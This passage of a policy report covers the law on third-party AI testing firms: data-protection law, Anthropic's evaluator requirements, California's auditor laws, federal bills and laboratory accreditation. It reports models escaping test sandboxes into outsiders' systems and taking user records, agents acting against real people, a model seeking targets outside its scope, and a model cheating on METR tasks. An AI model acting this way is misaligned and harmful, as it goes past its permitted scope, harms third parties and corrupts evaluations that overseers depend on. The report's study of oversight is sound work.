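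Data protection law applies if the test involves personal data, as it did when Opus 4.7 downloaded user records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to secure the personal data they control and, in most cases, to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it. It covers organisations established in the EU, and some outside it that sell to people there or monitor them. It is debatable whether a testing firm "controls" data that a model collected by mistake, since nobody decided to collect it.

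The California firm might have fewer duties. The state's main privacy statute exempts many small businesses, and its breach law requires the business that owns or licenses the data to notify residents. If the firm's model broke into another company during a test and took customer records, that company would have to notify its customers, and the testing firm might have no duty under that law to tell them.

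Consumer protection law deals mainly with what a firm claims about itself. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include advertising a sealed test environment that was not sealed. Its authority extends to companies that operate for profit, and largely leaves out genuine charities. Irregular and METR could make the same false claim about containment and face different regulators. (Neither is known to have done so.)

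Most public information about the Irregular incidents comes from the companies' own inquiries, and METR's review depends on an agreement with Anthropic. A private reviewer cannot compel a testing firm to hand over its records or make its staff give interviews. A court or a regulator with jurisdiction could do both, but it would first have to find a breach of one of these general laws to investigate.

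### Rules that developers write

Because there is so little public law, the most specific rules for a hacking test come from the client. Anthropic published its requirements for evaluators on 31 August 2026, a month after it disclosed its first incidents. It writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to these requirements. They apply in full to hacking-related evaluations that partners run with their own harnesses, agents or sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The right-hand column of the table matches each requirement with an accident from the summer that it might have prevented or limited.

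| Requirement | What the evaluator should do | Related failure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Run tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default; allow a connection only to the model's API; keep the API keys outside; verify all this before every evaluation | Irregular's environment had an open connection |
| Exceptions for internet access | Work with Anthropic to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope | UK AISI's agents used deliberate internet access to act against real people |
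| Escape testing | Have the model inspect the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox | OpenAI's models broke out of its in-house environment |
| Solvable tasks | Confirm that the model can complete the challenge in principle | Claude Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable and looked for others |
| Explicit scope | State the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, as instructions | None of Anthropic's prompts had stated which systems were in scope |
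| Real-time monitoring | Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic; alert a person and end the run if it leaves its scope | Nobody noticed the January incident for seven months |

Under the rule about scope, evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if an engineer has left internet access on by mistake. The claim would then be false, and a model may treat real systems as part of the simulation, which is close to what happened in Irregular's environment.

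These are sensible precautions that reflect Anthropic's own failings, and it is applying them to its own tests as well. Before July, it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the tests had finished. Anthropic writes that its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones.

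The list has large gaps as regulation, though. The published version does not mention insurance, or how soon an evaluator must report an accident and to whom. Anthropic does not say what happens to a firm that breaks its commitment, or whether anyone will inspect the firm's environments. Presumably Anthropic could withdraw access to its models, a serious penalty for a small firm. But a developer in a hurry to release a model might be reluctant to do that. Anthropic can also revise the list at any time, and plans to refine it in consultation with its partners.

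The burden would fall unevenly. Continuous monitoring and lengthy escape tests take staff time and computing power, and evaluation rounds are already short. A firm with four clients could also face four sets of requirements. If the clients differ on internet access, for instance, the firm would have to rebuild the test for each of them or apply the strictest rule to all.

The industry's earlier guidance focused on protecting developers' secrets. In its 2025 report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum listed "security readiness" among the key elements of an effective assessment. It recommended that assessors follow strict data-handling protocols, keep confidentiality agreements and control access to sensitive information. They should show they can do this before receiving privileged access, and the developer should give them only the information they need. A firm could follow all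 of these recommendations without isolating its test network from the internet.

The Forum also promised a follow-up that would map its terms for different kinds of assessment to existing standards. The 10 September 2026 copy of Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists neither that follow-up nor any later report on third-party assessments.

RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, studied the same problem further. Its paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. The Google-supported study drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts from developers, testing firms, government and elsewhere. It appeared in May, two months before the first disclosures.

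The study divides access into three levels. At the lowest, an evaluator can only send requests to the model and read its answers. The middle level adds partial access to the model's internals or the ability to fine-tune it, and the highest gives full access to its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and training data. Hurel and colleagues also rate the risks of each type of access, such as theft of the model or stolen login details. They rate being able to change a model's internals as the most dangerous type of access, and being able to send it requests as among the least dangerous.

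That ranking makes sense for a study about protecting models, but it is a poor guide to the danger to outsiders, because a hacking test can run entirely on requests to an API. Hurel and colleagues recognise that models may misbehave, but they limit the study mainly to human attacks and mistakes. By "accidental exposure" they mean leaks of sensitive information about the model. They mark it as not applicable in the matrix's row on tools and network access, where a model might reach a real company. This focus shows what experts were worrying about in the months before the accidents came to light.

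Its proposed contract terms are still useful for the California firm. They include a security assessment before the evaluator gets access, an end date for that access, and duties to notify the other side of incidents and breaches. Evaluators would have to tell the developer about certain dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. In exchange, they might receive a liability waiver for good-faith research. The study assigns the technical controls to developers alone and nearly all the procedural and contractual controls to both sides. It assigns no controls to the evaluator alone. For a firm that builds its own test environment, that division would not cover the part of the work that went wrong in 2026.

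### Why nobody wrote the rules

One explanation is that outside testing was voluntary until recently. Legislators tend to regulate a profession closely once the law requires people to use it, as with company auditors. AI developers have mostly chosen whether to hire an evaluator, and even the EU's expectation comes through a voluntary code. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. This explains the lack of rules on competence fairly well, since legislators have little reason to certify the writer of a report that nobody has to commission or act on. It explains the lack of rules on containment less well, because a test can break into a stranger's computer just as easily when it is voluntary.

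Size thresholds only weakly explain why so few rules bind AI testing firms. SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, so a testing firm that trains none is outside the law whatever its size. The law also exempts companies below its computing and revenue limits. A 20-person testing firm is far below both, but one with $10 billion in revenue would be outside the law too. The thresholds show which companies legislators had in mind when they wrote these laws, but they are not evidence that anyone considered testing firms and decided to exempt the small ones.

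There is better evidence for the explanation that the science was not ready. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that frontier capability evaluations lacked technical standards, which made results hard to compare, and that standards for qualifying or accrediting assessors were at an early stage. The wider field of AI auditing has a similar problem. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, and kept 58. Of those, 65.5% proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one, and the proposals covered more than 28 approaches. The review supports the explanation only indirectly, because it covers a different kind of work from frontier hacking tests and its searches date from November 2024.

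A legislator could reasonably hesitate to write a competence test for such an immature discipline. But keeping a model inside its test network doesn't require agreement on how to measure the model's hacking ability, and security engineers have long experience of isolating machines and watching network traffic. Anthropic drew up its list in about a month. The immaturity of the science is therefore a better reason for caution about accreditation than for having no basic safety rules.

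The last explanation is that officials feared driving away scarce testers. NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, warned in a 2024 report on AI accountability that overly stringent or concentrated credentials "could artificially constrain the supply of evaluators". It also expected that demand for highly qualified, strictly independent people could exceed supply, raising costs at least in the short term. The Code's exemption for developers that cannot find an evaluator suggests that its drafters anticipated a shortage too.

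The same NTIA report shows that stricter rules had supporters. The American Institute of CPAs, an accountants' group, wanted AI auditors to be professionally licensed and independently inspected. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, argued that auditors should be liable for falsely assuring people that a system complied. By 2024, then, officials had heard the case for regulating auditors. But NTIA was giving advice, and its worry about the supply of auditors does not prove that legislators in California, New York or Brussels left testing firms out for that reason.

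A simpler possibility is that few people thought a test could endanger outsiders. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. The Forum's report and the RUSI study both treated security as protecting the model and the developer's information, and Anthropic had overlooked third-party evaluations in its security work. Legislators passed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and experts drafted the Code, before any developer had disclosed that a model had left a test environment and entered an outsider's system.

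## What do the 2026 American laws on AI auditors require, and whom do they miss?

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, the day Anthropic reported the fourth incident in Irregular's environments. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state before they carry out certain audits. SB 813 creates a voluntary status, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both bills, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan. In Illinois, SB 315 requires frontier AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year.

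Both California laws center on the "covered AI audit", an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that a company has implemented for an AI system or model and that are necessary for compliance with state law. Most of AB 1405's rules apply to a firm like Irregular only if a hacking test meets that definition.

### What AB 1405 asks of an auditor

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency and paying an annual fee, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a firm to give its contact details, list the California laws under which it audits and describe its services in up to 500 words. The firm must also file its standard operating procedure, including the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its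 methods are accurate, though it may redact trade secrets. It must list any relevant accreditations but doesn't need to have any. The agency publishes all this next to a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

The law's text does not let the agency refuse to register a firm because its staff are unqualified. Its competence requirements apply only after registration, when the firm must make sure that the people on each audit collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills. The firm must also follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist, but few exist for hacking tests.

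After each covered audit, the auditor gives the client a signed and dated report. It has to state:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results, with the documents needed to support them
- measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the client has implemented and followed its internal safety standards, so far as they fall within the scope
- the limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access
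- that the auditor followed AB 1405

The item on limitations could be useful because an auditor with too little time or access would have to say so in writing. SecureBio, for example, had four days to examine a model. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the client, and neither of them has to publish it or give it to the state.

The conflict rules prohibit an audit if the auditor has a financial, business or other tie to the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie by itself. Auditors may not evaluate systems or processes that they materially designed or operated for the client. Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while at the client's company must wait 12 months before auditing it. The rule on auditors going to work for clients is weaker. Earlier versions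 of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can join the client as soon as their work on it ends.

Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documentation for at least ten years. They may not stop employees from reporting violations of AB 1405 to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the agency, or punish them for doing so. This protection covers only reports of AB 1405 violations, so an engineer who reported that a test environment had an open internet connection would need reasonable cause to believe that this broke one of AB 1405's rules, such as the duty to follow industry standards.

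Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The law sets no fines. It also sets no specific penalty for a firm that audits without ever registering, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on California's general law against unlawful business practices.

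Licensed accountants must still register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports and conflicts of interest if they follow their profession's own standards and their report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures. The accountants' rules are not necessarily easier, but an accounting firm already knows them, while a 30-person start-up has to build its procedures around new ones.

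### The voluntary status under SB 813

SB 813 does not require anyone to become an IVO, or any developer to hire one. The bill, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to decide what an auditor must show to be designated. Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, with enough documentation for the agency to verify their claims. The application therefore tests an auditor's competence, unlike registration under AB 1405.

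The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system or model and identify suitable metrics and methods, whether it has enough technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may take payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results.

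The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take into account failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence, and "lapses in cybersecurity". That last phrase is the closest either law comes to covering the accidents in Irregular's environments. A test network accidentally connected to the internet is a cybersecurity lapse in the ordinary sense, but the agency could read the phrase more narrowly, as a failure to protect clients' secrets, which is what "security" meant in most earlier guidance on testing firms. Even on the wider reading, an IVO that lost its designation could keep running hacking tests, because SB 813 doesn't forbid anyone to work without one.

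Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises its standards and methods and describes changes to its application information, its governance policies or any sources of funding that bear on its independence. The IVO may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it has left out and why. The law does not require the report to include the number of tests, their results or any accidents, so an IVO could let a model break into a stranger's database and still file a complete report without mentioning it.

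Developers may still have a reason to pay for audits that no California law requires. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law-firm summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it says the exact meaning is unclear. An audit could also hurt the company that bought it if the company ignored a deficiency the audit listed.

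The clause might also matter to a testing firm. A firm that runs a model in its own environment is arguably "using" it, so someone harmed when a test escapes that environment could sue the firm over that use. The firm could then cite an audit of its containment in its defense, if it had paid for one and the agency had identified a suitable standard. This would reward careful firms somewhat, but the agency has not yet identified any standards.

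### When the duties begin

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought forward some of their deadlines. Mondaq's summary gives two dates for the auditor register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) supports the later date.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes IVO application requirements, procedures and criteria | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
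| Agency opens the auditor register, sets fees and starts taking misconduct reports | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered covered AI audits begins | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |
| Agency recommends further changes to AI safety law | None | 16 November 2026 |

Auditors will be able to register up to 13 months before registration becomes mandatory. AB 1405 places nearly all its duties on "registered" auditors, so a firm that registers in December 2027 takes on the conflict rules and the ten-year record-keeping a year before its competitors have to. It might still register early to show clients a registration number. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will be responsible for both 2027 deadlines, and could amend the order but not the dates in the laws.

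### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois goes further than California by creating demand for audits. SB 315 requires developers to implement their own frontier AI safety frameworks, and from 2028 a third party must report every year on whether they are doing so.

The developer writes the framework, so the audit can only be as demanding as the developer's promises. An auditor might find full compliance at a company whose framework does not cover how outside firms run hacking tests. But a company that has published a detailed framework can no longer ignore it and assume that nobody will check.

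This is compliance work, and it suits an accountant better than a company that builds simulated networks for models to attack. The testing company's results could be evidence in the audit if the framework requires such tests, but the company would not have to write the annual report itself. Ya Libnan describes a Massachusetts Senate bill that would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, which is much closer to the testing company's business. Anthropic supports the bill, and OpenAI supports a narrower version.

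A developer will probably use one framework for several states. An auditor who assesses that framework for Illinois would then also be assessing controls that California's SB 53 requires, and might have to register in California from 2029.

### Three firms and one definition

The definition of a covered AI audit determines whether AB 1405 applies to, for example, an accountant who checks whether a developer follows its safety framework, a company that measures models' hacking ability in its own test environment, or a non-profit that tests a publicly available model for free.

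| Firm | Is it assessing the developer's controls, processes or systems? | Does state law make them necessary? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant checking a safety framework | Yes | Yes, because SB 53 makes large developers follow their frameworks | Covered |
| Company measuring hacking ability | Arguably not, because it is measuring the model | Perhaps, if the developer's framework promises such tests | Probably outside |
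| Non-profit testing a public model unpaid | No | Not relevant | Outside |

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the controls that put a framework into practice are necessary for compliance with state law. The accountant must therefore register, but can use the profession's own rules on independence and reports.

AB 1405 almost certainly does not cover the non-profit, because the non-profit sends questions to a public model and scores the answers without examining anything the developer does internally. It also works on its own initiative, whereas the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system or model "on behalf of a third party". If a developer invited the same non-profit to check whether staff had followed the company's framework, the non-profit would probably have to register even if it charged nothing, because the law bans unregistered people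 from conducting a covered audit as well as from selling one. METR, which takes no money from AI companies but works with several of them, could be in that position.

#### Why the hacking company is probably outside

The definition covers "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for" a model, whereas the company measures the model's skill at hacking, which is not a control that anyone implemented. The company's report need not include a conclusion about the developer's compliance. SB 53 does not require developers to commission a hacking test, so the company can also argue that state law does not make its work necessary.

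The definition's history gives this reading some support. According to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, AB 1405 once covered audits "of an AI system or model" when a state statute required them. The final version refers instead to the controls around the system or model. That wording is familiar from accounting, where auditors examine a company's internal controls.

#### The best argument that it is inside

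The same change also widened the law to cover audits that no statute requires, as long as compliance depends on the controls being examined. For example, a developer may promise in its framework to test each new model's hacking ability and to add safeguards if the model reaches a threshold. SB 53 requires the developer to keep that promise. The testing is then a process the developer has implemented for its model, and compliance depends on it. If the company also tests whether the safeguards stop the model from helping with an attack, it is fairly literally assessing systems "implemented for" the model.

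SB 813 strengthens the argument. It uses the same definition of a covered audit and defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, but it selects IVOs for their expertise in "assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model", which suggests that covered audits have something to do with testing models. IVOs also need not audit compliance with state law to register with the agency. The sponsors' stated purpose supports the argument too. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the industry should not grade its own homework. Testing firms do much of the outside evaluation.

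This argument works better for tests of safeguards than for tests of ability. A company that measures a model's hacking ability for a developer is carrying out the process the developer promised in its framework, not checking whether that process is sound. If the company then audited the process, it would run into AB 1405's rule against evaluating its own work, because it had designed and run the test. So a firm that tests safeguards and reports whether the developer has met its own framework is probably covered, while one that only measures ability probably isn't. Many firms do both kinds of work for the same client.

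A firm unsure whether it must register could do so anyway, because the form is short and the fee should be modest. It would then have to follow the conflict rules whenever it did covered work, but a firm that wrongly decided not to register could be breaking the law. The agency can adopt regulations and could clarify before 2029 which firms must register.

Registration would have had only a limited effect in Irregular's case. The firm is in Tel Aviv, but AB 1405 does not limit the ban to firms based in California, so selling a covered audit to a San Francisco developer would probably bring Irregular under it. If its tests had counted as covered audits, Irregular would have had to keep the documentation behind its results for ten years, which would have helped anyone who later searched for incidents. But it would not have had to check whether its environment was connected to the internet.

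### What the laws lack, and what California may add

AB 1405 and SB 813 deal mainly with auditors who are biased, careless or dishonest in their conclusions. They do much less for a company that finds an escaped AI agent in its database. Neither law requires insurance, or requires an auditor to tell the state or the computer's owner when an agent escapes from a test. Neither gives the auditor a right of access to the model or the developer's records, so a developer can still decide how much the auditor sees.

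The executive order asked the agency to recommend, among other things, whether to require on-site IVOs at large developers and whether to make developers report more kinds of cases in which they lose control of a model. The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency. Four outside experts in technology and governance advised on it. The report's best-known proposal would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, but several others concern auditors more directly.

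CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or technical expertise. They would turn state standards into testing procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Developers would have to undergo this testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel soft pressure to stay on good terms with the labs.

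The table compares the two laws with the published accounts of the recommendations.

| Possible duty on a testing firm | AB 1405 | SB 813 | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a test of competence before starting work | No; must staff each covered audit competently | Only if it wants IVO status | Licence for IVOs |
| Carry insurance | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Isolate its test environment | No | No; cybersecurity lapses may count towards suspension | Not mentioned |
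| Tell the state about an incident | No | No | Wider reporting; 48 hours for critical incidents, down from 15 days |
| Tell affected third parties | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Give its findings to the state | No | No; reports on its methods only | Yes, without redactions |

The 48-hour limit would shorten the deadline in SB 53, which applies to developers. Unless the legislature extends the duty to IVOs, a testing firm that found evidence in its logs of an intruding model would still report only to its client, and the 48 hours might not begin until the client heard about it. The recommendations would also extend California's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. This might help staff at testing firms if legislators count employees of a developer's supplier as the developer's contractors.

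If state law required hacking tests and accepted them only from licensed IVOs, the hacking company would need a licence for that work, whatever "covered AI audit" means. It might still not need one for tests that a developer chose to commission.

The report's recommendations are not binding, and California's legislators could not introduce new bills before 7 December. Meanwhile, the state is trying to use existing law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents in the same week that Newsom released the report, according to CalMatters. The suit is against a developer rather than an auditor, but it may show how far existing law can hold a company responsible for what its models do to outsiders.

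### The federal position

The federal government has so far relied on promises. Companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but they would break no law by dropping it. The accord also puts no duties on the auditor. A developer could keep its promise by working with a large accounting firm, a five-person start-up or a non-profit, and the public would have no common standard for comparing them.

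The main bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would require some AI developers to get outside audits. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties. Its duties would vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, according to the sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The sponsors say it would focus oversight on the largest developers, so it would affect testing firms mainly by creating new demand for audits.

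Anthropic has been circulating a rival draft that deals with evaluators more directly. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story based on Politico's reporting, independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically assess both the developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

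Unlike the California laws, the draft would require a testing firm to report some information to a government. But it covers only very large harms that a model might cause. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If an evaluator's own test broke into a small company's database, the harm would be far below that threshold. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

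Congress had passed neither bill by mid-October, when it was out of session for the midterm elections. Democrats then won both chambers, but their leaders have not settled how they will handle AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House. If the FRONTIER Act has not become law by early January, it will lapse and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

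A federal law could also undo some of California's requirements. Anthropic's draft would override certain state laws, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules. California's ban on unregistered audits does not begin until 1 January 2029, two days before the next Congress ends, so federal legislators have almost a full term to replace it before it takes effect.

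## How does laboratory accreditation work, and could AI evaluations meet it?

AB 1405 requires California's AI auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. Testing laboratories have had such a standard for decades. A town that sends its drinking water to a laboratory can't check the lead reading itself, so it picks a laboratory that an outside body has found competent to measure lead in water. A government that relies on a test of an AI model's hacking ability is in a similar position, but has no list of competent firms to pick from. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that there are no criteria or institutions for accrediting AI evaluators.

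### From the standard to the test report

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 17025, a voluntary standard that sets out what a competent testing laboratory has to do. National accreditation bodies, such as DAkkS in Germany and Cofrac in France, assess laboratories against the standard. ISO and IEC do not. An accreditation body sends assessors to a laboratory to read its procedures, go through past results and watch its staff work. If the assessors are satisfied, the body accredits the laboratory for a list of named tests, called its scope. The laboratory can then put the accreditation mark on its reports of those tests, but not on other reports.

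Accreditation bodies must themselves meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, which requires them to be impartial, use competent assessors and reassess each laboratory at least every two years. They inspect one another against it, and those that pass agree to recognise each other's accreditations. IAS, an American accreditation body, advertises in *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a page for prospective customers, that this recognition helps laboratories get their reports accepted abroad. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors all work for DAkkS, explains that each EU country has a single accreditation body, which is a non-profit public authority. The United States has several, which compete for customers.

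Accreditation also creates routine work. According to New Mexico State University's *Commitment to Quality*, an accredited food safety laboratory there takes part in outside comparisons of its microbiology results, audits itself regularly and corrects the faults it finds.

Different kinds of work have different standards, and AI testing firms do several of them.

| Standard | Whom it covers | Nearest equivalent in AI testing |
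|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | A body that would assess testing firms |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A firm that runs hacking tests and reports scores |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which often rely on professional judgement | A reviewer of a developer's risk report, as METR was for Anthropic |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A body that certifies an AI product |
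| ISO/IEC 17021-1, with 42006 for AI | Certifiers of management systems | An auditor of how a company manages its AI |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisers of comparisons between laboratories | A body that has several firms test the same model |

ISO/IEC 42006, an AI-specific standard published in 2025, covers bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that 42001 is not a technical specification for individual AI systems. An auditor accredited under 42006 may therefore know a lot about how companies assign responsibility for AI risks but be unable to run a hacking test.

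Marketing language can also mislead, because a company can align itself with a standard without the outside check that accreditation requires. In October 2026, TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, announced a partnership with QuantPi, which tests AI systems under a quality system "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025. TÜV SÜD does not claim in the announcement that QuantPi is accredited.

### What an assessor would ask of a hacking test

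To be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, an AI testing firm would have to show an assessor that it has identified threats to its impartiality, including commercial pressure, and removed or reduced them. Clients can still pay for tests. Even a manufacturer's own laboratory can be accredited, so an AI developer's in-house testers could apply too.

The firm must also show that its method works. If the firm designed the test itself, it must validate the method by gathering evidence that the method suits its intended use. ISO/IEC 17025 suggests several ways to do this, such as comparing the results with those of another method, or changing the test conditions to see how much the results change. For a hacking test, the firm could vary the harness, the wording of the prompt and how much computing power the model may use. If a small change in wording moves the score by 20 points, the firm must control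 the wording or report a much larger uncertainty.

Laboratories have to identify the sources of uncertainty in their results and estimate their combined effect. A margin of error that reflects only the number of tasks would not be enough for a hacking test, because the harness and the scoring rule can affect the result much more.

The firm would also have to compare its results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist, and it would need a procedure for handling faulty work. For example, if a scoring script had marked correct answers as wrong for a month, the firm would have to work out which results were affected and, where necessary, tell clients and recall reports.

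A careful firm could probably meet most of these requirements now, though it would take some staff time. Comparing results with other firms is harder, because they have to run the same test.

### Comparing three firms

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and scores each one's result:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value that the organiser treats as correct, and σ is the permitted spread. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score more than 2 but less than 3 away from zero is a warning, and the laboratory has to investigate any score 3 or more away from zero.

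Say three firms run the same 100-task test on the same model. The organiser has set X at 40% and σ at 5 percentage points.

| Firm | Reported score | z when X is 40% | z when X is 49%, the average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| B | 47% | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| C | 58% | 3.6 | 1.8 |

With X at 40%, firms A and B pass and firm C has to investigate. But if the organiser had no value of its own and used the average of the three results, all three would pass. A comparison among fifty water laboratories can use a consensus value because one bad result barely moves it. Few firms test frontier models, so one outlier could move the consensus much closer to its own result.

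Some of the difference between firms is luck, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If the model had a 40% chance of solving each task, the standard error of its score would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points, and about 95% of scores would fall between 30% and 50%. Luck alone could explain firm B's 47%, but is unlikely to explain firm C's 58%. Since a σ of 5 points is about the same size as the variation from luck, it allows for almost no legitimate differences in method.

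The standard error could also be smaller. If the model always solves 30 of the tasks, never solves 50 and has an even chance on each of the other 20, its average is still 40%, but the standard error falls to about 2.2 points. Firm B's result would then be more than three standard errors too high, which suggests a real difference in its harness, but its z-score of 1.4 would still pass.

Running every task ten times would shrink an error of 4.9 points to about 1.5. But it would take ten times the computing power, and Irregular says it typically has only 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation round.

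The organiser's value can also be uncertain. If the 40% came from a single run, it might have the same 4.9-point error. Organisers can allow for this by dividing by √(σ² + u²) instead of σ, where u is the uncertainty of the organiser's value. Firm C's score would then fall from 3.6 to about 2.6, which counts as a warning instead of a failure.

The larger difficulty is that a model's score depends on how well the tester draws out its abilities, whereas the amount of lead in a water sample is fixed. A firm that reports a higher score than the others may have built a better test harness. If the purpose is to find out how dangerous a model could be, the firm with the highest honest score may have done the best work, yet a proficiency test would penalize it for differing from the other firms.

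An organiser could get around this by planting a weakness in a model, so that it knows the right answer in advance, and checking which firms find it. This method would suit red teaming and tests of safeguards, but it would reveal less about whether a firm can find the upper limit of a very capable model's abilities.

Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests for AI evaluators, run by organisers that meet ISO/IEC 17043. They suggest hiding some of these tests in evaluators' ordinary work, to see whether evaluators perform as well when they don't know they are being tested. Hiding tests would be difficult in frontier testing, where a firm usually knows whose model it is testing and has agreed terms with the developer.

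### When the harness or scoring rule changes the result

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. The confidence interval around the lowest estimate excluded the other two. Such an interval covers the uncertainty under one scoring rule, but not the uncertainty about which rule to use.

An assessor would ask METR to define what it was measuring. If METR wants to measure the longest tasks a model completes by legitimate means, it should count cheating as failure. If it wants to know whether a model has an ability at all, a cheating attempt might reveal nothing, and excluding it could make sense. ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't specify which aim is better, but it would push a laboratory to choose one and write its rule for scoring cheating into its method before testing.

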